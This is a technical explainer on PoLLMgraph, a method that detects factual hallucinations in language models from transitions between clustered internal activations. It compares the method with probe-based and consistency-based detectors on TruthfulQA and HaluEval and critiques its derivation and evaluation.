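# PoLLMgraph: detecting language model hallucinations from transitions between internal states

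## What a hallucination detector can observe, and the idea behind PoLLMgraph

PoLLMgraph (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, Findings of NAACL 2024) is a method for detecting hallucinations, which are fluent but factually false answers, in large language models. It is named after the polygraph. Most detectors judge an answer by its wording or by the probabilities the model gave to its words. PoLLMgraph uses numbers that the model computes internally while it generates the answer. It follows those numbers from one word to the next and estimates whether the sequence resembles sequences from known false answers.

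### Tokens, activations and hallucinations

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The text so far passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. The seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 has 32 layers, each of which computes 4,096 numbers per token. The model uses the last layer's activation to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks one token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

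In this cycle, the model never revises a token it has already generated. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trace some false statements to this. In their example, a sentence begins "Pluto is the". Pluto used to count as the smallest planet, so "smallest" is a likely fourth word, but it leaves very few true ways to finish the sentence. A 2023 version of GPT-4 went wrong at that word, well before the end of the sentence, and called Pluto the smallest dwarf planet in the solar system, although it is the second largest.

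"Hallucination" covers more than factual error in much of the literature. *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, a survey by Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), separates factual hallucinations, which conflict with established facts, from answers that ignore the user's instructions or contradict themselves. PoLLMgraph deals with the factual kind.

A detector gives each answer a score, with higher scores for answers more likely to be false. Researchers mostly compare detectors by their AUC-ROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucination scores higher than a randomly chosen factual answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Researchers can calculate the AUC-ROC without choosing a threshold, but a user has to choose one to decide which answers to flag. If only one answer in fifty is false, most of the answers flagged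 by a detector with a good AUC-ROC can still be factual.

### Three levels of access

What a detector can work with depends on who runs it. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, a benchmark that runs 16 detectors under one protocol, sort them by access:

- Black-box detectors use only text. Anyone who can send questions to a model can run them.
- Gray-box detectors also use the probabilities of the tokens, which some commercial services expose and others withhold.
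- White-box detectors use the model's internals, such as its activations, and so need a model with open weights or the cooperation of the company that runs it.

A detector could also check an answer against an outside database, but Zhu and colleagues set this aside as impractical because it takes so much reference material.

Zhu and colleagues argue that white-box access is a more realistic assumption than it looks, because the company that serves a model is usually the one responsible for catching its false answers, and it has access to the activations. This seems right for those companies, but it leaves out customers, auditors and outside researchers who can reach a closed model only through its interface. The models whose activations they analysed all had downloadable weights. They also expect internals to be more informative than outputs, because they think hallucinations originate in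 a model's internal representations. The results in OpenHalDet support a weaker claim, that richer access raises the best attainable performance but does not guarantee an improvement. Some white-box detectors do worse than simple gray-box ones.

### Detectors that use text or token probabilities

The paper compares PoLLMgraph with three black-box methods, all of which look for inconsistency. The best known is SelfCheck. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) reasoned that a model asked the same question repeatedly will tend to repeat facts it was trained on, while invented details will change. Zhu and colleagues generate a main answer without sampling randomness, then 20 more with it. They score how well the main answer agrees with the others by averaging three measures: the similarity of the sentences, whether multiple-choice questions about the main answer get the same replies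 from the other samples, and how probable the main answer's words are given the words in the samples. They do not report two other variants from Manakul and colleagues, in which a second model judges directly whether the answers support or contradict each other.

*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) introduced LMvsLM, a method based on courtroom questioning. An examiner model generates questions about a claim, the model that made the claim answers them, and the examiner gives a verdict after at most five rounds. The same model can play both roles under different prompts. In one of the paper's examples, the model claims that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. When asked directly who the god of marriage is, it answers Hymenaeus, and the examiner rejects the claim.

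RV(QG), short for reverse validation by question generation, checks whether a model can identify the subject of a passage from the details it wrote. The method comes from *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection* (Yang, Sun and Wan, 2023). If a model has written a few lines about a chemist, it is asked to turn them into a question that leaves out the chemist's name, and then to answer that question. If it doesn't give the chemist's name, some of the details were probably wrong. The method was designed for passages about a named person or thing, and it is less clear how to apply it to an answer about, say, what happens when people crack their knuckles.

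The gray-box rival, which the paper labels Uncertainty, is token entropy. At position $t$ the model gives each vocabulary item $v$ a probability $p_t(v)$, and the entropy of that distribution is

$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v)\,\log p_t(v).$$

Entropy is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. Manakul and colleagues give the example of a model completing "Lionel Messi is a", where it will put most of its probability on "footballer". After "John Smith is a", the model has little information for choosing the next word. To use made-up numbers, a probability of 0.97 on one word and 0.01 on each of three others gives an entropy of about 0.17, while 0.25 on each of four words gives about 1.39.

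This use of entropy comes from *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation* (Xiao and Wang, 2021), which mainly studied image captions. In captions from a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, 3% of the verbs generated at the lowest entropies were wrong for the picture, compared with 44% at the highest. The hallucinations in that study are words that the picture does not support, not false statements about the world. Entropy also rises for harmless reasons, such as when several words would fit equally well. Zhu and colleagues wrote their own version of this detector because Xiao and Wang had released no code.

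### The two question sets

How well such signals work depends a good deal on the questions. The paper's first set is TruthfulQA, which Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote to draw out common misconceptions. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, conspiracies and fiction. (Zhu and colleagues give 873 in their main text and 817 in their appendix; the larger number is a misprint.) One question is whether coughing can stop a heart attack, and another is what happens if you smash a mirror. The largest GPT-3 model answered that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues tested a first batch of questions on that model, discarded those it reliably got right, and kept 437. They then wrote 380 similar questions without testing them.

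These questions are hard for a consistency check. Lin and colleagues looked for falsehoods that are likely given the training data because people repeat them so often. A model that has learned the story about the mirror may well give it 20 times out of 20, with low entropy each time, and SelfCheck and token entropy would then miss the error. So TruthfulQA probably makes white-box methods look somewhat better by comparison than questions on which models guess would.

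In TruthfulQA, Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I don't know" and "No comment" both qualify. If many of the answers in the factual class are evasions, any detector can get part of its score by recognising evasive phrasing.

The second set is the question-answering part of *HaluEval* (2023), with 10,000 records. According to *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests, the questions come from HotpotQA, a collection based on Wikipedia. Each record holds a question, a true answer and a false one. ChatGPT wrote several false answers to each question, and a filtering step kept the most plausible one. HaluEval's developers acknowledge that the quality of these answers depends on how well ChatGPT followed complicated instructions.

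That weakness does less harm here because Zhu and colleagues take only the questions from the two sets and let each model under test generate its own answers. They label those answers with a version of GPT-3 that they fine-tuned for the purpose, so the ready-made answers are used only to train the GPT-3 model.

### Probes on the last token

Even when a model states a falsehood confidently, its activations may show signs that the statement is false. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) looked for such signs in LLaMA-7B using probes, small classifiers trained on activations. They ran the model on TruthfulQA questions followed by ready-made true or false answers and recorded activations at the last token. They then fitted a separate linear probe to each attention head (a part of a layer that brings in information from earlier tokens). Probes on many heads did no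 better than chance, but the best one, in the 14th layer, separated true from false answers with 83.3% accuracy on held-out question-answer pairs.

Li and colleagues also report a 40% difference between probe accuracy and the accuracy of the model's own answers. The comparison is rough because classifying given answers and writing new ones are different tasks, but it suggests that the activations contain information missing from the output. Li and colleagues wanted to make the model's answers more accurate by shifting activations in the "true" direction, a technique they call inference-time intervention (ITI). Zhu and colleagues borrow only the classifier, which they change to a single logistic regression on the last layer.

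The paper's Internal State probe is Azaria and Mitchell's, also known as SAPLMA. It is a small neural network with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. Azaria and Mitchell trained it on simple statements about topics such as cities, animals and chemical elements. They always tested it on a topic left out of training, so that it could not succeed by learning the subject matter. They tried five layers of each language model as input. For OPT-6.7b, one of the two models, the 20th of 32 layers worked best on average, with 71% accuracy against 64% for the last layer. Zhu and colleagues used the last layer.

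Latent Activation, also called contrast-consistent search or CCS, comes from Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. It rests on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. The method completes each question once with "yes" and once with "no", and records both activations. It subtracts the average activation of each group, so that the probe cannot simply pick up on the final word, and then learns a mapping from activations to probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ that makes this quantity small:

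$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1. The second rules out the trivial solution in which both equal 0.5. The formula uses no labels, although someone still has to decide which end of the scale means "true". Zhu and colleagues nevertheless list CCS among the methods that need labelled reference data, and give it the same data as the other two probes.

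In the paper's experiments, all three probes take their input from the last token of the last layer. ITI and Internal State differ only in their classifiers.

### From one activation to a path

Zhu and colleagues think that this discards important information. They hypothesize that hallucinations are "likely driven by the model's internal state transitions", which would mean that the path of activations through an answer carries information that its endpoint lacks. The Pluto sentence shows why this is plausible. If an answer goes wrong at the fourth word, the activations around that word are a natural place to look.

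A transformer's last token can attend to every earlier token, so its activation could in principle summarize the whole answer, but it may not. Azaria and Mitchell point out that the last layer is mostly devoted to predicting the next token, and at the end of an answer that task may have little to do with whether something went wrong a dozen tokens earlier.

The hypothesis also combines two claims, that tokens before the last one are informative and that their order is informative. A detector can use the first without the second. By default, OpenHalDet averages the activations over all the tokens of an answer, which keeps some information from every token but discards their order. If PoLLMgraph beats a last-token probe, either claim could be the reason. Neither would justify the word "driven", since a path can be a good indicator of hallucination without causing it.

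To describe a path, Zhu and colleagues draw on earlier work on recurrent neural networks (Giles and colleagues, 1989; Omlin and Giles, 1996). A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a vector at each step. One can divide the vector's infinitely many possible values into regions, note which region the network moves to after each symbol, and write the moves down as a finite-state machine, which is a short list of states with rules for going from one to the next. This machine is small enough for a person to inspect. Zhu and colleagues apply the same approach to a language model's activations, as some of them had already done in LUNA, an earlier analysis framework.

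The analogy is looser than the paper implies. In a recurrent network, the next state depends only on the current state and the new symbol, as in a finite-state machine. A transformer's activation at one token depends on all the tokens before it, so a rule based only on the previous step will miss some of what determines the next activation. But PoLLMgraph does not need exact rules. It replaces them with probabilities, estimated from a modest number of answers labelled as factual or hallucinated, and only has to determine under which label a new path is more likely.

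## How the algorithm turns activations into a hallucination score

PoLLMgraph replaces each token's activation with a cluster number, so an answer becomes a list of cluster numbers. Zhu and colleagues call the clusters abstract states and the list a trace. The method learns from reference data, which consists of answers labelled $y=1$ if hallucinated and $y=0$ if factual.

### From activations to abstract states

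The models in the main experiments have 13 billion parameters, and a Llama model of that size computes 5,120 numbers per token at each layer. PoLLMgraph shortens this list with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a collection of activations varies most and describes each activation by its coordinates along those directions. PoLLMgraph keeps the first 1,024 coordinates by default. PCA ignores the labels, so it could discard a direction that separates true answers from false ones if activations vary little along it.

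The next step groups the shortened activations. A Gaussian mixture model treats them as a set of overlapping clouds, 250 by default, each with its own centre, shape and share of the tokens. The usual rule gives each token the number of the cloud most likely to have produced it:

$$o_t = \arg\max_i \; \pi_i\,\mathcal{N}(z_t;\mu_i,\Sigma_i),$$

where $z_t$ is the shortened activation of token $t$, and $\pi_i$, $\mu_i$ and $\Sigma_i$ are the share, centre and shape of cloud $i$. The result $o_t$ is the token's abstract state, and $o_{1:n}$ is the trace of an answer with $n$ tokens. In the paper's illustration, a model answers that water vapor is denser than air, and its trace includes states 14, 61, 21 and 4. These numbers are only names. State 14 is no closer to state 15 than to state 200.

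Zhu and colleagues also try a grid, cutting each of $K$ PCA coordinates into $M$ equal intervals and using each of the resulting $M^K$ cells as an abstract state. They do not give $K$ or $M$, but the grid cannot use the default of 1,024 coordinates. Even with two intervals per coordinate, there would be about $10^{308}$ cells. Practically every token would have its own cell, and no two answers would share a state. The grid results presumably come from far fewer coordinates. *LUNA* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2023), which shares two authors with PoLLMgraph, used grids over 3, 5 or 10 coordinates.

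On Alpaca-13B's answers to TruthfulQA, AUC-ROC rose as Zhu and colleagues increased the number of abstract states, or clusters, from 50 to 250. The Gaussian mixture did about as well as K-means, a simpler method that assigns each point to the nearest centre, below 150 states and clearly better above that. The best number of states may be higher than 250, but they say limited computing resources kept them from testing more. They also tried 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 PCA coordinates on four models, and detection improved up to about 1,024 and then levelled off.

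These tests support the default settings but may overstate their performance. According to its instructions, the released code accepts a separate validation set, but Zhu and colleagues do not say in the paper whether they used one to choose the settings. If they chose the settings using the same answers that produced the headline results, those results are somewhat too high.

### The Markov model

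The simpler way to score a trace is a Markov model (MM), which assumes that each abstract state depends only on the one before it. PoLLMgraph estimates one set of probabilities from the false reference answers and another from the factual ones:

$$\Pr(o_{1:n}, y) = \Pr(y)\,\Pr(o_1\mid y)\prod_{t=2}^{n}\Pr(o_t\mid o_{t-1}, y).$$

All of these come from counting. The prior $\Pr(y)$ is the share of reference answers with label $y$, and $\Pr(o_1\mid y)$ is the share of those answers that begin in a given state. If the false answers leave state 14 fifty times, and ten of those moves lead to state 61, the estimated probability of that transition in a false answer is 0.2. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a new answer is a hallucination:

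$$\Pr(y=1\mid o_{1:n}) = \frac{\Pr(y=1)\,\Pr(o_{1:n}\mid y=1)}{\sum_{y'}\Pr(y')\,\Pr(o_{1:n}\mid y')}.$$

A small example with made-up numbers shows how this works. Suppose there are two abstract states, A and B, and half of the reference answers are false. The probabilities needed are these:

| | If false | If factual |
|---|---|---|
| Start in A, or start in B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A to B | 0.8 | 0.3 |
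| B to B | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| B to A | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The trace ABB has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.28 if the answer is false and 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.06 if it is factual. The equal priors cancel, so the probability of a hallucination is 0.28 / 0.34, or 0.82. For BBA, the two products are 0.105 and 0.12, which gives 0.47. Both traces contain one A and two Bs, but their scores differ because the Markov model's probabilities depend on which state follows which.

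The number of possible transitions makes their probabilities hard to estimate. With 250 abstract states, there are 250 × 250 = 62,500 possible transitions for each label, or 125,000 in all. The smallest reference set in the paper has 82 answers. At an average of 25 tokens each, those answers would contain about 2,000 transitions, leaving at least 98% of the cells in the two tables empty. An empty cell means a probability of zero, and a single zero makes the whole product zero. If this happens under both labels, Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero.

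The standard fix is smoothing, which adds a small amount to every count. Zhu and colleagues must have done something similar, but they do not describe it. The choice of method could matter a lot, because most new answers probably contain transitions that never occur in such a small reference set.

### The hidden Markov model

The hidden Markov model (HMM) adds a set of latent states, 100 by default, that nobody observes directly. Each token has a latent state $s_t$, which depends on the previous token's latent state and which "emits" the abstract state $o_t$ with some probability. Zhu and colleagues chose this model because hallucinations may have several different causes, and the latent states give it room to represent them. The probability of a trace is a sum over every possible sequence of latent states $s_0,\dots,s_n$, or $s_{0:n}$ for short:

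$$\Pr(o_{1:n}) = \sum_{s_0,\dots,s_n} \Pr(s_0)\,\prod_{t=1}^{n}\Pr(o_t\mid s_t)\,\Pr(s_t\mid s_{t-1}).$$

The Baum-Welch algorithm fits the transition and emission probabilities, starting from a guess. It uses the current probabilities to calculate how likely each latent state is at each token of each trace, then treats those likelihoods as fractional counts and re-estimates the probabilities from them. It repeats these two steps until the probabilities settle, and each repetition makes the observed traces more probable or leaves them equally probable. The result may be only locally optimal, so different starting guesses can produce different models. The formulas for this stage contain no $y$, so the HMM learns how traces usually run before it learns anything about which ones are false.

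The next stage, semantics binding, uses the labels. For each reference answer, the Viterbi algorithm finds the most likely sequence of latent states. It moves through the trace one token at a time and keeps only the most likely path to each latent state, so it avoids comparing all $100^n$ sequences. PoLLMgraph then counts how often each latent state occurs in the false answers and in the factual ones. If latent state 43 accounts for 6% of the tokens in false answers, then $\Pr(s=43\mid y=1)$ is 0.06.

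Every token takes the label of its whole answer, so harmless opening words in a false answer count as hallucinated along with the mistake. This does limited damage because similar words also open factual answers, and a latent state that is equally common under both labels has little effect on the score.

Decoding does depend on order. Suppose there are two latent states, and the first emits A with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.2. An answer is equally likely to start in either, and at each step it stays in the same latent state with probability 0.9. The most likely sequence for the trace ABA puts all three tokens in the first latent state, even though that state seldom emits B, while the most likely sequence for BBB puts all three in the second. The same abstract state can therefore count towards different latent states, depending on its neighbours.

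### The last simplification removes token order from the score

To score a new answer, Zhu and colleagues begin with a version of the HMM whose probabilities depend on the label:

$$\Pr(y\mid o_{1:n}) \propto \sum_{s_{0:n}} \Pr(y)\,\Pr(s_0\mid y)\prod_{t=1}^{n}\Pr(s_t\mid s_{t-1},y)\,\Pr(o_t\mid s_t,y).$$

They then make an assumption of conditional independence, in a single sentence. It replaces $\Pr(s_t\mid s_{t-1},y)$ with $\Pr(s_t\mid y)$, and $\Pr(o_t\mid s_t,y)$ with $\Pr(o_t\mid s_t)$. The replacements supply exactly the quantities that Viterbi counting and Baum-Welch have produced, but they have a consequence that the paper does not discuss. No factor now connects one latent state to the next. The sum over sequences splits into a separate sum for each token, the probabilities for $s_0$ add up to 1, and what remains is

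$$\Pr(y\mid o_{1:n}) \propto \Pr(y)\prod_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{s}\Pr(s\mid y)\,\Pr(o_t\mid s).$$

A product is the same whatever the order of its factors, so any rearrangement of a trace gets the same score.

To illustrate this, suppose the two latent states from the decoding example have shares of 0.3 and 0.7 in false answers, and 0.7 and 0.3 in factual ones. A token in a false answer is then in abstract state A with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41, and in B with probability 0.59. In a factual answer, the probabilities are 0.69 and 0.31. The trace ABB has probability 0.41 × 0.59 × 0.59 = 0.143 if the answer is false and 0.69 × 0.31 × 0.31 = 0.066 if it is factual, which makes the probability of a hallucination 0.68. BBA has the same factors, so its probability of a hallucination is also 0.68, whereas the MM gave ABB 0.82 and BBA 0.47.

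Taking logarithms makes the structure plainer:

$$\log\frac{\Pr(y=1\mid o_{1:n})}{\Pr(y=0\mid o_{1:n})} = \log\frac{\Pr(y=1)}{\Pr(y=0)} + \sum_{t=1}^{n} w(o_t), \qquad w(o) = \log\frac{\sum_s \Pr(s\mid y=1)\Pr(o\mid s)}{\sum_s \Pr(s\mid y=0)\Pr(o\mid s)}.$$

Each abstract state has a fixed weight, and the detector adds up the weights of the states in the answer. In the example, B has a weight of +0.64 and A has a weight of −0.52. A simple spam filter adds up evidence from the words in an email in the same way, regardless of their order. Because the weights accumulate, long answers tend to get more extreme scores than short ones. Song and colleagues avoided this in *LUNA* by averaging their state scores, and that average does not depend on order either.

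This account follows the printed formulas, and the experiments may have used something else. The instructions with Zhu and colleagues' code describe only a demonstration of the MM and do not explain how the HMM computes its score. The paper's illustration gives the water vapor answer a "sequence hallucination score" of 2.74, which cannot be a probability. It might be a log-odds, equivalent to a probability of about 0.94, but Zhu and colleagues do not define the score.

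Despite this result, word order still has some influence. It affects Baum-Welch fitting and Viterbi decoding, and therefore the weights. A transformer's activation at each token also depends on the text before it, so shuffling the words of an answer would change its abstract states. The grid version may also share a feature with *LUNA*, in which Song and colleagues slid a window of up to three tokens along the trace before applying the grid. If so, the abstract states themselves would include some local order.

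Even so, the derivation is hard to reconcile with the paper's explanation of why the method beats probes, which is that it uses "temporal information", meaning the transitions between states. The HMM versions, which scored highest, do not use transitions when they score a new answer, though the MM versions do. If the formulas describe what the researchers ran, the HMM's success is better evidence that tokens before the last one are informative than that their order is. A simple test would be to shuffle each new trace before scoring it. The HMM's AUC-ROC should not change, while the MM's should fall if transitions matter.

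Order could still help a detector that used it. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) compares a linear probe on activations with a recurrent network that processes the sequence of activations in both directions. The linear probe had an AUC-ROC of 0.543 to 0.574, and the recurrent network reached 0.631 to 0.637. Both were tested on finding the hallucinated tokens within an answer, which is harder than judging the answer as a whole. Some of the recurrent network's gain may come from the extra context of neighbouring tokens rather than from their order.

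### How much the labels have to teach

The simplification leaves very few numbers to estimate from labelled answers. In the MM, all 125,000 transition probabilities come from labels. The HMM has a table of 100 × 100 transitions and another of 100 × 250 emissions, but Baum-Welch fits both without labels. Labels are needed only to estimate the share of each latent state among false answers and among factual ones, about 200 numbers in all. Keeping $\Pr(s_t\mid s_{t-1},y)$ would have required estimating 20,000 transition probabilities from labelled answers.

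This may be why the HMM can work with fewer than 100 labelled answers and why it does better than the MM. The HMM is especially useful for rare abstract states. If a state never occurs in the false reference answers, the MM can't learn about it from their transitions, but the HMM can still give it a sensible weight through latent states that emit both it and more common states.

The paper has no experiment that would confirm this explanation. Zhu and colleagues never vary the number of latent states. They also leave out the most obvious comparison, which is to count how often each abstract state occurs under each label. This method would need 500 numbers and no HMM, and would produce a score of the same form. If it performed nearly as well as PoLLMgraph, the latent states would add little.

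Zhu and colleagues also use the shares from semantics binding to score individual words, showing which ones contributed to a verdict. When Alpaca-13B answered that Barack Obama is "44 years old", those three words scored 0.52, 0.67 and 0.51, well above the rest of the sentence. Another answer correctly names Joe Biden as president but gives his inauguration date as January 20, 2009. "January" scores 0.56 and "20" scores 0.63, while the year, which is the mistake, scores 0.11.

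These word scores are scaled values of $\Pr(s_t\mid y=1)$, so a high score means that a latent state is common in false answers. The state may be just as common in factual answers, in which case it isn't evidence for either label. The weight $w(o)$, which compares the two labels, would better show what led to the verdict.

### Missing details and the forecasting claim

Rebuilding PoLLMgraph from the paper requires guessing several details besides smoothing and the grid. The most important is which layer the activations come from. Users of the released code set it with an argument called the block index, but Zhu and colleagues do not report the value they used. The three probes use activations from the last layer, which is not always the most informative. If PoLLMgraph used a different layer, that choice could explain part of its lead over the probes.

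Zhu and colleagues also do not specify the shape of the Gaussian clouds. A cloud that can stretch in any direction in 1,024 dimensions has 524,800 separate numbers in its covariance matrix, and there are 250 clouds. The few thousand tokens in the reference data could not determine so many numbers, so the clouds probably had a simpler shape or were fitted to many more tokens. PCA, the Gaussian mixture and Baum-Welch all work without labels, so they could have been fitted to a large collection of unlabeled answers. If that collection included the test answers, the detector would have had a small advantage that it would lack in live use.

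The PoLLMgraph abstract describes a method for "detection and forecasting", which suggests that it could flag an answer before the model has finished writing it. This is mathematically possible, since both the MM and the HMM can score the first few states of a trace. In the MM example, the probability of a hallucination for ABB goes from 0.50 after one token to 0.73 after two and 0.82 after three. For BBA it goes from 0.50 to 0.64 and then down to 0.47, so a system that stopped any answer above 0.6 would have cut off BBA after two tokens, even though its final score makes it slightly more likely to be factual than hallucinated. How often this would happen with real answers is unknown, because all the AUC-ROC figures in the paper are for complete answers.

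## How it compares with black-box detectors and probes

Zhu and colleagues ran their main comparison on the 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama, Llama 2, Alpaca and Vicuna. All four belong to one family, since Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of Llama that other groups trained further to follow instructions or hold conversations. Each model answered the questions from TruthfulQA and HaluEval in its own words, and each detector had to rank that model's false answers above its factual ones.

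### A language model decides which answers are false

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model on the question sets to label the new answers, because checking every answer by hand would have cost too much. Every AUC-ROC in the paper therefore measures agreement with this model's labels, and the paper doesn't report how often those labels match human ones. For example, the model labelled "The happiest place on Earth is Disneyland" a hallucination, although the sentence is closer to a slogan than to a factual claim.

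Random errors by the judge pull every detector's score towards 0.5. If half the answers were false and the judge mislabelled one in ten at random, a perfect detector would score 0.90. PoLLMgraph's best score in the main comparison is 0.88, which would be nearly perfect at that error rate, so the judge probably made fewer random errors.

Systematic errors are more worrying because a detector can learn them. Zhu and colleagues mention "manually labelled reference data" when they introduce the method, but the only labelling procedure they describe for the experiments is the judge. If the judge also labelled the reference answers, PoLLMgraph and the probes could learn its errors in training and score higher in the test for repeating them. SelfCheck, RV(QG) and token entropy aren't trained on the judge's labels, so the comparison would favour the trained detectors over these three. It wouldn't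 favour PoLLMgraph over the probes, or the reverse.

A judge model still matches human verdicts much better than ROUGE, a common alternative that measures how much wording an answer shares with a reference answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) compared both methods with human verdicts on 200 answers, chosen to include many on which the two methods disagreed. The agreement score with the human verdicts was 0.72 for the judge, GPT-4o-mini, and 0.14 for ROUGE. But people accepted about a quarter of the answers that GPT-4o-mini flagged as false.

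A detector's measured performance can depend heavily on how the answers were labelled. *The Illusion of Progress* tests perplexity, a gray-box score based on how improbable the answer was under the model. On Mistral-7B's answers to real Google queries, perplexity had an AUC-ROC of 0.85 with ROUGE labels and 0.58 with the judge's labels. The paper covers only detectors that need no labelled answers, so its results don't show how much a change of judge would affect the scores of PoLLMgraph or the probes.

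### The scores

The reference data for TruthfulQA are 82 labelled answers, a tenth of the total, and the three probes use the same answers. The ranges in the table below cover the four models, and the PoLLMgraph rows combine the grid and Gaussian mixture versions.

| Detector | Access | TruthfulQA | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoLLMgraph, HMM | white-box | 0.83–0.88 | 0.71–0.75 |
| PoLLMgraph, MM | white-box | 0.64–0.73 | 0.62–0.69 |
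| Internal State | white-box | 0.64–0.67 | 0.62–0.65 |
| ITI | white-box | 0.62–0.67 | 0.62–0.64 |
| Latent Activation | white-box | 0.59–0.65 | 0.55–0.61 |
| Token entropy | gray-box | 0.52–0.54 | 0.55–0.58 |
| SelfCheck | black-box | 0.60–0.65 | 0.62–0.67 |
| LMvsLM | black-box | 0.61–0.69 | not reported |
| RV(QG) | black-box | 0.69–0.76 | not reported |

Zhu and colleagues report improvements over earlier methods of more than 0.2 on TruthfulQA and around 0.1 on HaluEval. Both figures are slightly generous. Depending on the model, the better HMM version beats the best rival in their main table by 0.18 to 0.22 on TruthfulQA and by 0.05 to 0.11 on HaluEval.

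PoLLMgraph reports no error bars. With 735 test answers, sampling error in each TruthfulQA score should be about 0.03 either way, far too little to explain a gap of 0.18. The choice of the 82 reference answers could matter more, but the paper has no repeated runs with different reference sets to show how much.

The HMM's lead is smaller on HaluEval partly because SelfCheck does better on HaluEval than on TruthfulQA for three of the four models. This fits the expectation that the common misconceptions in TruthfulQA are hard to detect with consistency checks.

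### Access to internals does not settle the ranking

The paper's first main conclusion is that white-box methods typically beat gray-box and black-box ones. The HMM results support this, but the probe results mostly don't. RV(QG), which uses only text, beats the best probe on every model by 0.04 to 0.09. It also beats both MM versions on Llama and Llama 2. Only the HMM clearly beats it, by 0.12 to 0.15. RV(QG)'s results are strong for a method designed for passages about a single named subject, and the paper reports them only in its appendix. RV(QG) also scores 0.76 on answers from GPT-4, whose activations outside researchers cannot read.

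Latent Activation scores lower than SelfCheck in six of eight comparisons. These results may understate SelfCheck's performance, because Zhu and colleagues average three measures, two of which are close to chance on TruthfulQA (0.51 to 0.55). The third, based on word probabilities, scores 0.59 to 0.65 on its own.

In OpenHalDet, a more recent comparison, Li and colleagues ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets, with answers from Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. PoLLMgraph was not among the detectors. For the smallest Llama model, the average AUC-ROC was 0.66 for black-box, white-box and gray-box detectors alike. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, white-box and gray-box detectors averaged about 0.65, and black-box detectors averaged 0.61.

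Those averages combine detectors that scored very differently despite having the same access to the model. On question answering, SAPLMA, the probe that Zhu and colleagues call Internal State, scored between 0.74 and 0.81 depending on the model. CCS, which they call Latent Activation, scored between 0.54 and 0.62. Perplexity (0.67 to 0.76) and a SelfCheck variant in which a second model looks for contradictions (0.63 to 0.74) fell in between. The most obvious difference between SAPLMA and CCS is that SAPLMA learns from labels.

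*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detectors, again without PoLLMgraph, and found a similar pattern. Across 12 models, SAPLMA averaged 0.88 on HaluBench, a mixed set of questions, and SelfCheck averaged 0.56. The paper's text and main table give different results for another dataset, so the figures need some caution, but they are consistent with OpenHalDet's. The best current evidence for white-box detection comes from supervised probes, which usually use far more than 82 labels. OpenHalDet uses 60% of each dataset for training and another 20% for validation.

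Detectors that read activations also need less computation. In the PoLLMgraph experiments, SelfCheck needs 20 extra answers for each one it checks, whereas PoLLMgraph and the probes need only the answer being checked. Li and colleagues found that detectors which generate repeated answers consistently required more computation but were not always more accurate.

### With more labels, the probes nearly catch up

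Zhu and colleagues also varied the share of TruthfulQA answers used as reference data:

| Detector | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoLLMgraph, HMM | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Internal State | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Latent Activation | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| ITI | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

The caption says these results are for Alpaca-13B, but it is probably wrong, because the probes' scores at 10% match those for Llama-13B in the main results. Whichever model was used, the HMM's lead over the best probe shrinks from 0.18 to 0.05 as the number of labels increases. At 75%, only about 204 answers remain for testing, so the sampling error in a single score is around 0.05. The error in the difference between the two detectors is smaller because both are tested on the same answers, but a gap of 0.05 could still be due to chance.

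So the activations of the last token contain most of the information PoLLMgraph uses, or at least enough for a probe to do nearly as well. PoLLMgraph's advantage is that it needs fewer labelled answers, which matters in practice when people have to check each one by hand. With 82 labelled answers, it slightly outperforms an Internal State probe trained on about 613.

The size of the classifiers probably explains a good part of the difference. The Internal State network has about 1.35 million weights when its input is 5,120 numbers from a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, and 82 examples are very few for fitting that many weights. The HMM has far fewer parameters to estimate from the labels, and it learns from every token, while a last-token probe gets only one example per answer.

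A fairer comparison would use a small probe suited to scarce labels, such as a heavily constrained logistic regression on activations reduced with PCA and averaged over all the tokens. Zhu and colleagues did not try this. If such a probe came close to 0.85 with 82 labels, there would be little reason to use the more complicated method.

The Latent Activation row, which reports CCS, is strange because CCS does not fit its probe to labels, but its score rises from 0.65 to 0.84 as labelled data increase. It even overtakes ITI, which is trained on labels. In OpenHalDet, with 60% of the data available for training, CCS never averaged above 0.62 on question answering. CCS could benefit from the extra answers without using their labels, but a gain this large suggests that the two groups trained it differently.

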